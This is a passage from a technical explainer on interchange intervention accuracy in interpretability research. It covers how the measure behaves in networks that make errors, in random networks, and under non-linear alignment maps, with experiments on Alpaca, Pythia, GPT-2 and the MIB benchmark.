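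A second type of interval is usually much narrower. For each value the true IIA could take, the researcher imagines a gambler who bets against it, with stakes that depend only on earlier results. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher can rule out any value against which the gambler reaches that multiple. In the digit experiment with a 10% chance of swapping each neuron, this method needed 64 trials to establish that agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method.

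Searching for failures biases the measured success rate, but weighting the trials can correct this. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10% of the intended distribution and always fails, while every other swap succeeds. If half of the researcher's trials are of the failing kind, the raw success rate is 50%, although the IIA is 90%. To correct for this, the researcher weights each trial by its probability under the intended distribution divided by its probability under the distribution used for testing. The failing swaps get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

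To keep the weights from becoming very large, Asiaee draws a share 1 − α of the trials from the intended distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), and the simpler interval widens by the same factor. With α = 0.3 and 5,000 trials, it grows from 4.6 to 6.6 percentage points.

Directing the search did not clearly reduce the number of trials needed. To show that agreement was below 70%, the search that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 trials, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. To show that agreement was at least 90% in a borderline case, the directed search needed 3,800 trials, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. There were only five runs of each.

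These guarantees require a new, independent input for each trial, so they don't cover a large grid of swaps among the same few inputs. They also apply only to a single claim chosen beforehand. A researcher who tests 26 layers and reports the best one needs a wider interval. Dividing δ by 26, for example, widens the fixed-sample interval by about 37%. Asiaee also notes that the method can't establish whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure. In the example with x₁ and x₂, more trials on the same two inputs would only narrow the interval around the false model's perfect score.

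## Measuring structure in networks that make mistakes

A failed swap is easiest to interpret when the network answers every input correctly. If the network sometimes makes mistakes, a swap may fail because the high-level model is wrong, or it may be right and the network may have made the kind of error it also makes in normal runs.

Researchers account for a network's mistakes in three ways. They compare IIA with the network's behavioural accuracy instead of 100%, test only inputs that the network answers correctly, or change the high-level model so that it makes the same mistakes as the network.

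### Behavioural accuracy as an approximate ceiling

Suppose a network follows the hypothesised algorithm but gets 15% of inputs wrong, perhaps because it misreads some numbers. A swap should leave it in a state much like one that an ordinary input produces, so we might expect it to go wrong about 15% of the time after swaps too. An IIA of 85% would then be as high as we could hope for. To allow for this, researchers can rescale the score:

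rescaled IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (behavioural accuracy − baseline)

The baseline is the IIA of a site chosen without regard to the hypothesis, such as a random subspace. It serves much the same purpose as the inert-site score. A rescaled IIA of 0 means the site does no better than the baseline, and 1 means swaps succeed as often as the network answers correctly.

The ceiling is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on how mistakes affect swaps. Suppose a network has a behavioural accuracy of 85%. If a wrongly answered input spoils only the swaps in which it is the base, 85% of random swaps can succeed. If it also spoils those in which it is the source, only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, can succeed. A researcher who found an IIA of 72% in this network therefore couldn't tell from these two accuracies whether the hypothesis was wrong.

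The comparison also doesn't show which swaps fail. If a network scores 85% on both measures, it might fail only swaps involving inputs that it gets wrong, which would suggest ordinary errors, or it might fail swaps among inputs that it gets right, which would suggest a different algorithm.

### Alpaca and the price tags

In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied this kind of comparison to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if an item's price is between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gives the price. The researchers used only amounts that were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because of Alpaca's errors outside that range. Within it, Alpaca answered 85% of questions correctly.

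They proposed four high-level models, each of which would answer every question correctly:

- *Left boundary* has one variable, whether the price is above the lower bound.
- *Left and right boundary* has two variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound.
- *Mid-point distance* has a variable for the mid-point between the bounds. The answer is yes if the price is no further from the mid-point than half the distance between the bounds.
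- *Bracket identity* has one variable that stores both bounds.

Swaps can distinguish these models. For example, the base might have bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source might have bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both. Copying "the price is above the lower bound" from the source into the base should change the answer to yes, because 1.50 is below the base's upper bound. Copying the mid-point or the bracket should leave the answer at no.

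The researchers searched for sites with Boundless DAS. To learn how many rotated dimensions to swap, it replaces only a share m of the value in dimension k during training:

m = σ((k − l)/β) × σ((u − k)/β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and l and u are learned boundaries. Dimensions well inside the boundaries take almost all of their value from the source, and those well outside keep their base value. At first β is large, which blurs the boundaries so that gradient descent can move them. β shrinks during training, and the final test swaps each dimension completely or not at all. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

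The search covered seven layers and the tokens from the start of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA for each high-level model. The last column shows the paper's figures after applying the rescaling formula, with 0.85 as the ceiling.

| High-level model | Approximate baseline | Highest IIA | Rescaled IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
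| Mid-point distance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

For example, the calculation for bracket identity is (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.48. The baselines come from random rotations, and they differ because the high-level models predict a changed answer for different shares of the pairs. Bracket identity beats its baseline by 0.12 and the two-boundary model beats its own by 0.36, a wider gap than the one between their raw scores of 0.72 and 0.86.

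The researchers added a section on calibration after reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated. At a layer-10 site just after the price, the two-boundary model scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one, so most of its score above 0.5 depends on having found the right subspace. The mid-point and bracket models scored about 0.60 at the same site with a random rotation.

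A rescaled score of 0.48 doesn't mean that the bracket hypothesis is half right, because a site can beat the baseline by carrying something correlated with the bracket, such as the final answer. The score also depends on the baseline. In another test, the paper gives 66% for a rule that always chooses the most common answer. With 0.66 as the baseline, the rescaled score would fall to 0.32.

The search also left out the tokens that state the bounds, which Alpaca must still read somewhere. As with the model that stored the first object in the equality task, the low score is therefore evidence only against the claim that Alpaca carries the whole bracket forward to later tokens.

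Other tests support the idea of a ceiling, at least for this task. When the researchers fixed the bounds at 5.49 and 8.49, behavioural accuracy and the highest IIA for the left boundary were both about 0.94. With bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, the same rotation gave an IIA of 0.95, and behavioural accuracy was also 0.95. For the two-boundary model, behavioural accuracy was 0.84 and IIA was 0.83 both when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence before the instructions and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

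### When IIA exceeds behavioural accuracy

The left-boundary model's IIA of 0.90 is above the supposed ceiling of 0.85. The researchers suggest that some swaps put the network in a better state. For example, if the base price is just above the lower bound, Alpaca may get the comparison wrong. Copying in the result of an easier comparison could correct the mistake.

Swaps can also replace a clear result with a doubtful one, so this effect doesn't necessarily raise the average. But the swapped runs may be easier overall. For example, suppose a network gets 95% of "no" questions and 75% of "yes" questions right. If the two are equally common, its behavioural accuracy is 85%. If the predicted answer after a swap is "no" three times out of four, the same error rates give an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%.

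The search may also raise the score, because DAS chooses the subspace that produces the most predicted answers, and this can favour one that happens to correct some of the network's errors. Picking the best result from many sites and three runs adds some luck too. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and the best of 100 equally good, independent sites would exceed its true score by about 3 points on average. Luck could easily explain a score of 0.86, but probably not all of the excess over 0.85 in a score of 0.90.

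On a test set of 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, behavioural accuracy is 0 by construction, but the two-boundary model reached an IIA of 0.71. With output-changing pairs making up half the test, a swap that had no effect would score 0.5. This is because when a network with two possible answers gets the base input wrong, its unchanged answer counts as a success whenever the high-level model predicts a change.

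The pattern of scores across layers and tokens correlated at 0.84 with the pattern in the main test. The researchers conclude that Alpaca seems to use the same mechanism on these questions and may narrowly miss the right answer. That is plausible, though the drop from 0.86 to 0.71 suggests that the mechanism is less reliable on them. A search can also find a high IIA in a network that can't do the task at all, so an IIA above the ceiling isn't evidence that a hypothesis is particularly good.

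### Testing only correct answers

A simpler solution is to discard every input the network gets wrong. Behavioural accuracy on the remaining inputs is then 100%, and the usual scale for IIA seems to apply again.

In Alpaca, this raised the two-boundary model's highest IIA only from 0.86 to 0.88. If errors that also occur in normal runs had caused most of the failed swaps, the increase should have been much larger. The remaining 12% of failures could come from an imperfect site, an imperfect hypothesis, or ordinary errors. Ordinary errors are still possible because a swap effectively poses a new problem, which the network may get wrong even if it answered both original inputs correctly.

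Filtering out the inputs a network gets wrong hides how it processes them, and it may use a different procedure on those inputs. The remaining inputs support a claim about what the network does when it is right, but they give little help in predicting its failures. Filtering can also remove much of the data. If a network is right on 75% of inputs, it is right on both inputs in a random pair only about 56% of the time.

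This filter is nevertheless standard in current benchmarks. The part of *MIB* that tests methods for finding causal variables drops an example if the model is wrong on the base input or any of its source inputs. It measures faithfulness by IIA on most tasks. The exception is a task about completing sentences with the right name, where the high-level model predicts how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name to another. This task is scored by the mean squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower is better.

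The benchmark also uses sources selected to separate variables. In a multiple-choice question, the source can differ from the base in both the position of the correct answer and the answer letters. Swapping in the source's position should make the model give the base's letter at that position. Swapping in the source's answer should make it give the source's correct letter.

The table compares behavioural accuracy on all test inputs with IIA for DAS on the filtered ones. All figures are percentages.

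| Model and task | Behavioural accuracy | Variable | IIA, average over layers | IIA, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, questions on colours | 100 | Position of answer | 78 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, questions on colours | 100 | Position of answer | 77 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions on colours | 92 | Position of answer | 77 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 2B, easy science questions | 79 | Position of answer | 76 | 88 |
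| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions | 93 | Position of answer | 74 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-digit addition | 96 | Carried 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, two-digit addition | 65 | Carried 1 | 31 | 35 |

On the science questions, Llama is much more accurate than Gemma but has a slightly lower IIA. Gemma's best IIA is higher than its behavioural accuracy, which is possible because the filter removes its mistakes.

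The gap is clearest for Llama on addition. Llama gets 96% of sums right, and the test excludes the rest, so errors in normal runs can't explain its IIA of 65%. That is still well above the 25% or so that a swap with no effect would score. Half of the sources are random and change the carry about half the time, and the others always change it, as when the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The researchers call Llama's result a faint sign of success and Gemma's no better than chance.

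DAS gave the best results overall, as expected, since it trains its features on the high-level model's predictions. Methods that learn which neurons to swap also did well. Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a large set of features with only a few active at once, did no better than neurons. The best layer scored 65% with these features and 73% with neurons for the position of the answer in Llama's questions on colours.

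The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task applied the same test to outside entries. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered this part, with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. At best, these methods raised IIA in Llama from 64% to 79% for a city's country and from 70% to 79% for its language. On the carried 1, the only method entered matched DAS at 65% in the best layer.

The best IIA for the position of the answer in Llama rose from 91% to 94%. The hidden test set for that task has only 50 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points if each question is one independent trial. The city tests have 1,000 examples, and their improvements are much too large to be explained by sampling error, though they may still come from the flexibility of the non-linear maps.

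### Changing the hypothesis to cover the errors

A high-level model doesn't have to solve the task correctly to describe a network. *Interpretability at Scale* points out that IIA can reach 100% in a network that makes mistakes if the high-level model explains those mistakes.

Suppose a network compares prices by whole dollars only. It outputs "yes" when asked whether 3.20 is between 3.50 and 8.50, because it treats both 3.20 and 3.50 as 3. A random price falls in the same dollar as one of the bounds about 20% of the time, and half of those prices are on the wrong side, so the network would get about 10% of questions wrong. A high-level model with the same rule could match the network on every normal run and every swap. The network's behavioural accuracy would then be about 90%, but its agreement with the high-level model would be 100%.

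This hypothesis also predicts which questions the network will get wrong. For example, the Pizza algorithm explains why the modular addition network with a single circle fails on pairs of opposite points.

Researchers can keep adding exceptions to the high-level model until it covers every observed error, but a model that only lists the network's mistakes doesn't explain them. They therefore need to test the revised model on new mistakes, and on swaps where its predictions differ from the original model's. They also need to report how often the network is correct, because a high-level model that includes the errors can have a high IIA even when the network performs poorly.

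### Different hypotheses for different inputs

Even in a network that makes no mistakes, average interchange intervention accuracy can hide the fact that a hypothesis works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 with perfect accuracy. DAS found separate sites for the three numbers up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some swaps and wrong for others.

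They proposed that GPT-2 reaches different stages of the calculation at the same layer, depending on the input. A combined causal model therefore assigns each input to one of several hypotheses. If none of them explains an input, it goes to a trivial model that stores only the final answer. The researchers define the strength of the combined hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

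1. For each hypothesis, swap states in both directions between every two inputs. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they connect to the others. Add them to a group in that order, keeping only those that leave the group's average weight at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the hypothesis with the largest group and set those inputs aside.
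4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no hypothesis can explain any more of them at the chosen threshold.

The average weight within a group is the IIA over pairs of different inputs in that group. A small example in the paper has eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4. One hypothesis has an average weight of 8/28, or 0.29, over all eight inputs, but 0.45 within a group of five. A second hypothesis has no successful swaps among the other three. The result is an IIA of 0.45 with a strength of 5/8.

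Their other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". It had 64 possible inputs, and GPT-2 answered all of them correctly. At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, single hypotheses explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. With a threshold of 80%, each hypothesis alone covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing. In the addition task, combinations also helped mainly at thresholds of 90% and above.

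These percentages count inputs, but the score uses only swaps within each group. Suppose one hypothesis explains 32 of the 64 inputs and another explains 16 more. Coverage rises from 50% to 75% of inputs, but only from about 25% to 31% of input pairs. The method also uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to score them, so part of the improvement comes from selection. The logic task has no other inputs on which to check the assignment.

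### Finding inputs that can exchange states

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026) starts with one hypothesis and looks for groups of inputs on which it holds. The method has four steps.

1. Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly and choose a candidate site.
2. Connect two inputs if swaps in both directions match the high-level model for every variable.
3. Starting separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keep adding the input that leaves the highest share of connected pairs, as long as that share is at least 98%. Save the largest group found. To find further groups, remove it and search again.
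4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In the conjunction network, three of the six pairs are connected, and the largest fully connected group has two inputs. Requiring full connection is too strict for a large sample, because one failed swap can split an otherwise consistent group. The 98% threshold allows some exceptions. In a group of 100 inputs, it would even admit one that fails with all 99 others.

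Gemma's test with ten short statements, in which 24% of pairs were connected, shows how much this reduces coverage. The researchers used 512 prompts that Gemma had answered correctly, and the consistent group consisted mainly of questions about four of the ten positions. If all positions are equally common, those four account for 40% of inputs but only 16% of pairs. About 10% of the other pairs are still connected, so the hypothesis sometimes holds outside the group, but too rarely to support predictions.

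A search through many possible groups will find some agreement by chance, but much less than this. If 24% of pairs were connected at random, the largest fully connected group among 512 inputs would have fewer than ten members. About 200 of the prompts would ask about one of four positions. Two random questions about four equally common positions concern different positions three times out of four, so most swaps within the group should change the answer. A swap that had no effect would succeed only about 25% of the time. This makes the result much stronger evidence than the groups of cities that share a language, where a swap usually shouldn't change the answer.

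The classifier lets researchers predict whether the hypothesis will hold for a new input. A rule based only on position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs among them were connected. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs connected. The share of connected pairs is lower than the IIA because a pair is connected only if the interchange succeeds in both directions. If the two directions fail independently, an IIA of 90% gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% connected pairs. A classifier can raise either score by selecting fewer inputs, so researchers also need to report the share of inputs it selects.

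The experiments mostly use hypotheses with one variable, and the researchers expect large groups to be harder to find when there are several. A pair must match for every variable to be connected, so if each of three variables independently matched on 90% of pairs, only about 73% of pairs would be connected.

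## High intervention accuracy in networks that cannot do the task

Swapping activations can produce the predicted answers even in a network that does no better than guessing when it runs normally. This can happen when the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations before researchers swap part of them, is complex enough to do much of the calculation itself. A simple map can only rearrange what the network already represents.

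### Distributed alignment search on random networks

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 and also tested it on untrained networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, (w = x) = (y = z), these networks were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The input had 16 numbers, four for each of w, x, y and z, and the researchers varied the size of the hidden layer. DAS raised interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

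Their explanation is that a larger layer gives DAS more random structure to search through. Each neuron in a random layer responds to an arbitrary mixture of the inputs, and with enough neurons, some weighted combination of them will happen to push the output in the desired direction. The rotation also becomes more flexible as the layer grows, from 120 adjustable parameters for 16 neurons to about 1.3 million for 1,600.

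Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results from the small networks support this, but in the large networks even a rotation can produce some of the predicted answers when the network can't do the task. An IIA score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the score the same search reaches in a random network of the same size.

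### How a map can supply the answer

No alignment map can improve a network's behavioural accuracy. A swap between identical inputs changes nothing, because the inverse undoes the map exactly. A swap between different inputs, however, mixes two mapped states, and the inverse turns this mixture into new activations. A flexible map can learn to make these activations produce the desired answer.

We can build an extreme case by hand. Suppose a bad network for "p and q" has two hidden neurons and answers True whenever H1 is above 0.

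| p, q | H1 | H2 | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | −1 | 1 | False | True |
| True, False | 1 | 2 | True | False |
| False, True | −1 | 3 | False | False |
| False, False | −1 | 4 | False | False |

The network's behavioural accuracy is 50%. The alignment map re-expresses its four states as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either number alone identifies the input. The hypothesis is that the first number carries V1, the high-level model's copy of p.

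If the base is "False, True" and the source is "True, False", the swap produces (2, 3), which encodes both inputs. In the high-level model, p is True on the source and q is True on the base, so the answer is True. We can therefore define the inverse map to send (2, 3) to H1 = 1 and H2 = 5, which makes the network output True.

The 12 ordered pairs of different inputs produce 12 different mixtures. We can map each mixture to its own unused pair of activations, with H1 positive if the high-level model predicts True and negative if it predicts False. Such a map exists because, for any two equally long lists of distinct points, some invertible function maps one list to the other.

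All 12 swaps between different inputs now succeed, along with two of the four same-input swaps, so the IIA is 14/16, or 87.5%. Without the same-input pairs, it would be 100%. Because the map contains the rule for "and", the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce either output. If we changed where the map sends the 12 mixtures, the same network would fit the hypothesis that the first number carries q.

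### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The result covers joint swaps as well as single ones, but only for states that come from running the network on inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

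- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some set of activations makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to place each variable after those it depends on, with at least one spare neuron in every layer.
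- The network answers every input correctly.

The second and third assumptions are the least certain. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Other layers can lose information, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. But when the researchers ran a trained equality network on 1.28 million random inputs, no two produced the same activations, and they got the same result with ten random seeds. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose final layer is too narrow for some words ever to be the top prediction, although earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

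The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, much as in the example with "p and q". The map first re-expresses each layer so that each dimension alone identifies the full state. This is possible because the states are countable and the real numbers are not. After a swap, the copied dimensions identify the sources and a spare dimension identifies the base, so together they contain enough information to determine the algorithm's answer.

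The inverse map then has to send each mixture to activations that produce this answer. If one set of activations produces an answer outright, so does every set close enough to it, because a small change in the activations changes the output only slightly. There are therefore enough such sets for each mixture to have its own, and the map stays invertible.

The proof needs the fifth assumption for runs without interventions, which the map can't change. So if a network meets the other four assumptions and has perfect behavioural accuracy, every correct algorithm has a map with perfect IIA. Finding such a map therefore can't favour one of these algorithms over another, and IIA is no longer a separate test from behavioural accuracy.

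Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. If they allow every invertible map, the test becomes trivial, and there is no established principle for choosing which maps to allow between these extremes.

### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can find one. Their non-linear map is a reversible neural network. It splits the activations into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other, which subtraction can undo. More layers or wider ones make the map more complex.

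The first experiment used a trained equality network with three layers of 16 neurons and an accuracy above 99%. With linear maps, the IIA for the equality variables fell sharply by the third layer, as it had in 2023. With a ten-layer reversible map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The third layer therefore still contains the information needed to reconstruct the two comparisons, although no rotation isolates them.

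The researchers then tested networks without assuming that they could solve the task. In the first layer of an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the high-level model with both equalities. This was the best of five runs, but a swap with no effect would score only about 50%. Later layers of untrained networks were generally easier to align. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

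Even with the reversible map, IIA stayed at about 50% in the trained network for one hypothesis, the model that stores the identity of the first object, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. The map's accuracy on its own training data never exceeded 55% when it was trained on 1.28 million swaps, but exceeded 99% when it was trained on only 1,000, so it had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not to fit the large one.

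Distances between the network's states help explain why. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same values for both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pairs with different values. The network placed inputs that differed only in their objects close together, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. A map of limited complexity can therefore still reveal something about the network's structure.

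The other main experiment tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. A typical prompt says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the language model must answer "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Replacing the variable's value in this prompt with the value from a prompt where the giver is named first should therefore change the answer to "Kristi".

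Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a non-linear map in the middle layer reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. The researchers could also align the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which fail at the task, but with lower IIA than the random ones. They suggest that late in training, small models compress their states into fewer directions, which makes the information in them harder for the map to extract.

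So training lowered the IIA of the two small models. This makes sense if the score largely reflects how easily the map can recover the input. A random transformer keeps its inputs distinct, while a trained one may bring inputs closer together if the differences don't affect its predictions.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to master the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's behavioural accuracy.

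### Why the scores can diverge

The choice of test pairs allows this gap between the two measures. In the equality experiment, the researchers replaced one equality variable in a third of the examples, the other in another third, and both in the rest, so every example included an intervention. If a third of the examples had been run without one, a network with 50% behavioural accuracy could have reached an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 83%. A random language model can also reach 100% only if the test contains no runs without an intervention that the model gets wrong.

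An ordinary random sample contains too few pairs with identical base and source inputs for interchange intervention accuracy to reflect behavioural accuracy, so it is simpler to report behavioural accuracy separately, as Sutter and colleagues do.

Another check uses pairs in which the base and source share the variable's value, since swapping them shouldn't change the answer. If a network gets half its inputs wrong and its IIA is 100%, half of these swaps must turn a wrong answer into a right one. For the same network, an IIA of 80% on such pairs would still mean that at least 30% of the answers changed. This check follows from arithmetic and isn't a published test, but it would detect a map that supplies answers the network doesn't have. It can't do so in a network that always answers correctly, which is the case the theorem covers.

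### Can anything limit the map?

The proof uses a map that works like an enormous lookup table, so testing it on new inputs is an obvious safeguard. Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting and note that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. When they used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test set was low, so the map had learned something specific to the training names.

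This safeguard works less well for hierarchical equality, where the map reached over 80% intervention accuracy in an untrained network even though the test used new random vectors. A map that memorises its training examples fails on new objects, but one that has learned to compare objects can succeed on them. Testing on new inputs can therefore rule out memorisation without showing that the network itself does the computation. Researchers also have to decide how different the new inputs should be.

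Restricting the map to linear functions greatly reduces how much it can compute. The Pythia results suggest that this helps, since IIA followed the model's ability much more closely with linear maps than with the eight-layer map. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify treating this as evidence that the representation is linear. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's behavioural accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too. In the 2023 experiment, a rotation, which is also linear, raised IIA in random networks with very large layers.

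A linear search can also miss real structure. As Sutter and colleagues report, Csordás and others found in 2024 that recurrent networks use fundamentally non-linear representations in sequence tasks. Other studies found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A circle is less of a problem for DAS because a two-dimensional linear subspace can contain it. But when a linear search fails, the network may still use the variable in a form that the search can't isolate.

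Another approach comes from research on probes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers train a probe to predict arbitrary labels assigned to words. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe's accuracy shows how much it can memorise. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied this idea to causal abstraction in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that uses linguistic tasks.

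For interchange interventions, a researcher could run a control by replacing the high-level model's predictions with arbitrary answers and training an equally complex map to produce them. If the original map scores 95% on the real predictions and the control map scores 90% on the arbitrary ones, most of the 95% could come from the map itself. A control score of 55% would make the 95% much more informative.

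A control task with arbitrary labels measures how well a map can memorise, but a map can also learn a general rule. If every test used new random vectors, the map could not predict arbitrary labels for individual objects, so the control score would stay near chance. The map could still solve the equality task for an untrained network, and a researcher who subtracted the control score would wrongly credit the network with the map's ability.

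Running the same search on a random network controls for whatever the map can compute by itself, since that also raises the random network's score. However, the most flexible map reached 100% in the random Pythia models. No trained model can score higher, so the comparison can't distinguish the models that do the task from those that don't. A random network also isn't a neutral baseline, because it may preserve more of the input than a trained one.

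The comparison is more useful for choosing the map. Researchers could allow a more complex map only if its score in random networks stays close to that of a swap with no effect. This limit would be practical, but it would depend on the amount of training data and the type of map, so it wouldn't resolve the dilemma in principle.

Researchers could also report IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex. In the largest Pythia model, the map needed for a near-perfect score became simpler during training, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown. Similar proposals for probes include plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. These methods work well for comparing networks, but researchers still have to decide how to measure complexity and how much to allow.

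Results from random networks would also help explain the higher scores that Arad and colleagues report for non-linear extensions of DAS on facts about cities.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, even when a network does the task perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and counted the explanations that passed standard tests. Their alignments used groups of neurons directly, without a learned map.

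Their first network computes whether exactly one of A and B is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested two algorithms for this function. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether at least one is false, and returns true if both conditions hold. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and returns true if either holds. The search found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

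They also worked in the other direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that can produce the right answers by themselves. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. These had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, among networks with at least one valid explanation. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

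In these totals, Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain redundant copies of a calculation, so both locations could be correct. Two binary inputs also allow only 16 ordered pairs of input combinations, apart from small random variations in their values, so there are relatively few tests to rule out wrong explanations.

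Training on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, and the decline was significant up to four functions. The researchers had expected this because a network that has to compute more functions has less unused capacity. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to tiny logical tasks, though it doesn't prove that complete explanations of large networks are equally numerous.

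Whether it matters that an explanation is not unique depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Two alignments that pass every swap predict the results of those swaps equally well. But they may differ about other interventions or new inputs, and their equal scores are no reason to prefer either one's predictions.

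Many explanations can be equally simple, so choosing the simplest may not narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They favour stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. Gupta and colleagues' strictness loss imposes one such requirement, that swapping an unaligned part must leave the answer unchanged.

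### IIA compares only the outputs

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA depends on the high-level model only through its output after each swap, not directly on its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two high-level models that predict the same outputs for the tested swaps therefore always receive the same score with the same alignment.

One algorithm for answering a multiple-choice question might compare each option with the question until it finds a match. Another might eliminate wrong options until one remains. If both store the correct answer's position in a variable and then output the letter at that position, they predict the same answer for every swap of that variable. IIA can therefore support the claim that the network uses the position, but it can't show how the network works out the position.

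The intermediate variables still matter despite the objection, because they determine what the high-level model predicts after a swap. This is how DAS could separate the hypotheses about hierarchical equality. To separate the two multiple-choice algorithms, a researcher would have to add a variable for an earlier step and choose swaps for which the algorithms' predictions differ.

Muratore and Mathis use this limitation to simplify the search for a variable. The researcher provides a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them, rather than a complete algorithm. For the multiple-choice task, the list contains the four letters in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's preferences by position.

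The preferences come from the network itself. If it gives the letter C a probability of 0.70 and the other three letters 0.05 each, C's share of the total is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. If C is the second option, the rule assigns that 82% to the second option of the base question. Training then looks for a linear subspace that has this effect when swapped. The researchers avoid non-linear maps because they consider a successful alignment weaker evidence when the map is non-linear, citing Sutter and colleagues.

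On the *MIB* benchmark, this method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. In a held-out test, a version trained for both localisation and control produced 94.8% of the answers the researchers requested, without copying from a source prompt. Controlling a network's output therefore doesn't require a complete hypothesis about its algorithm.

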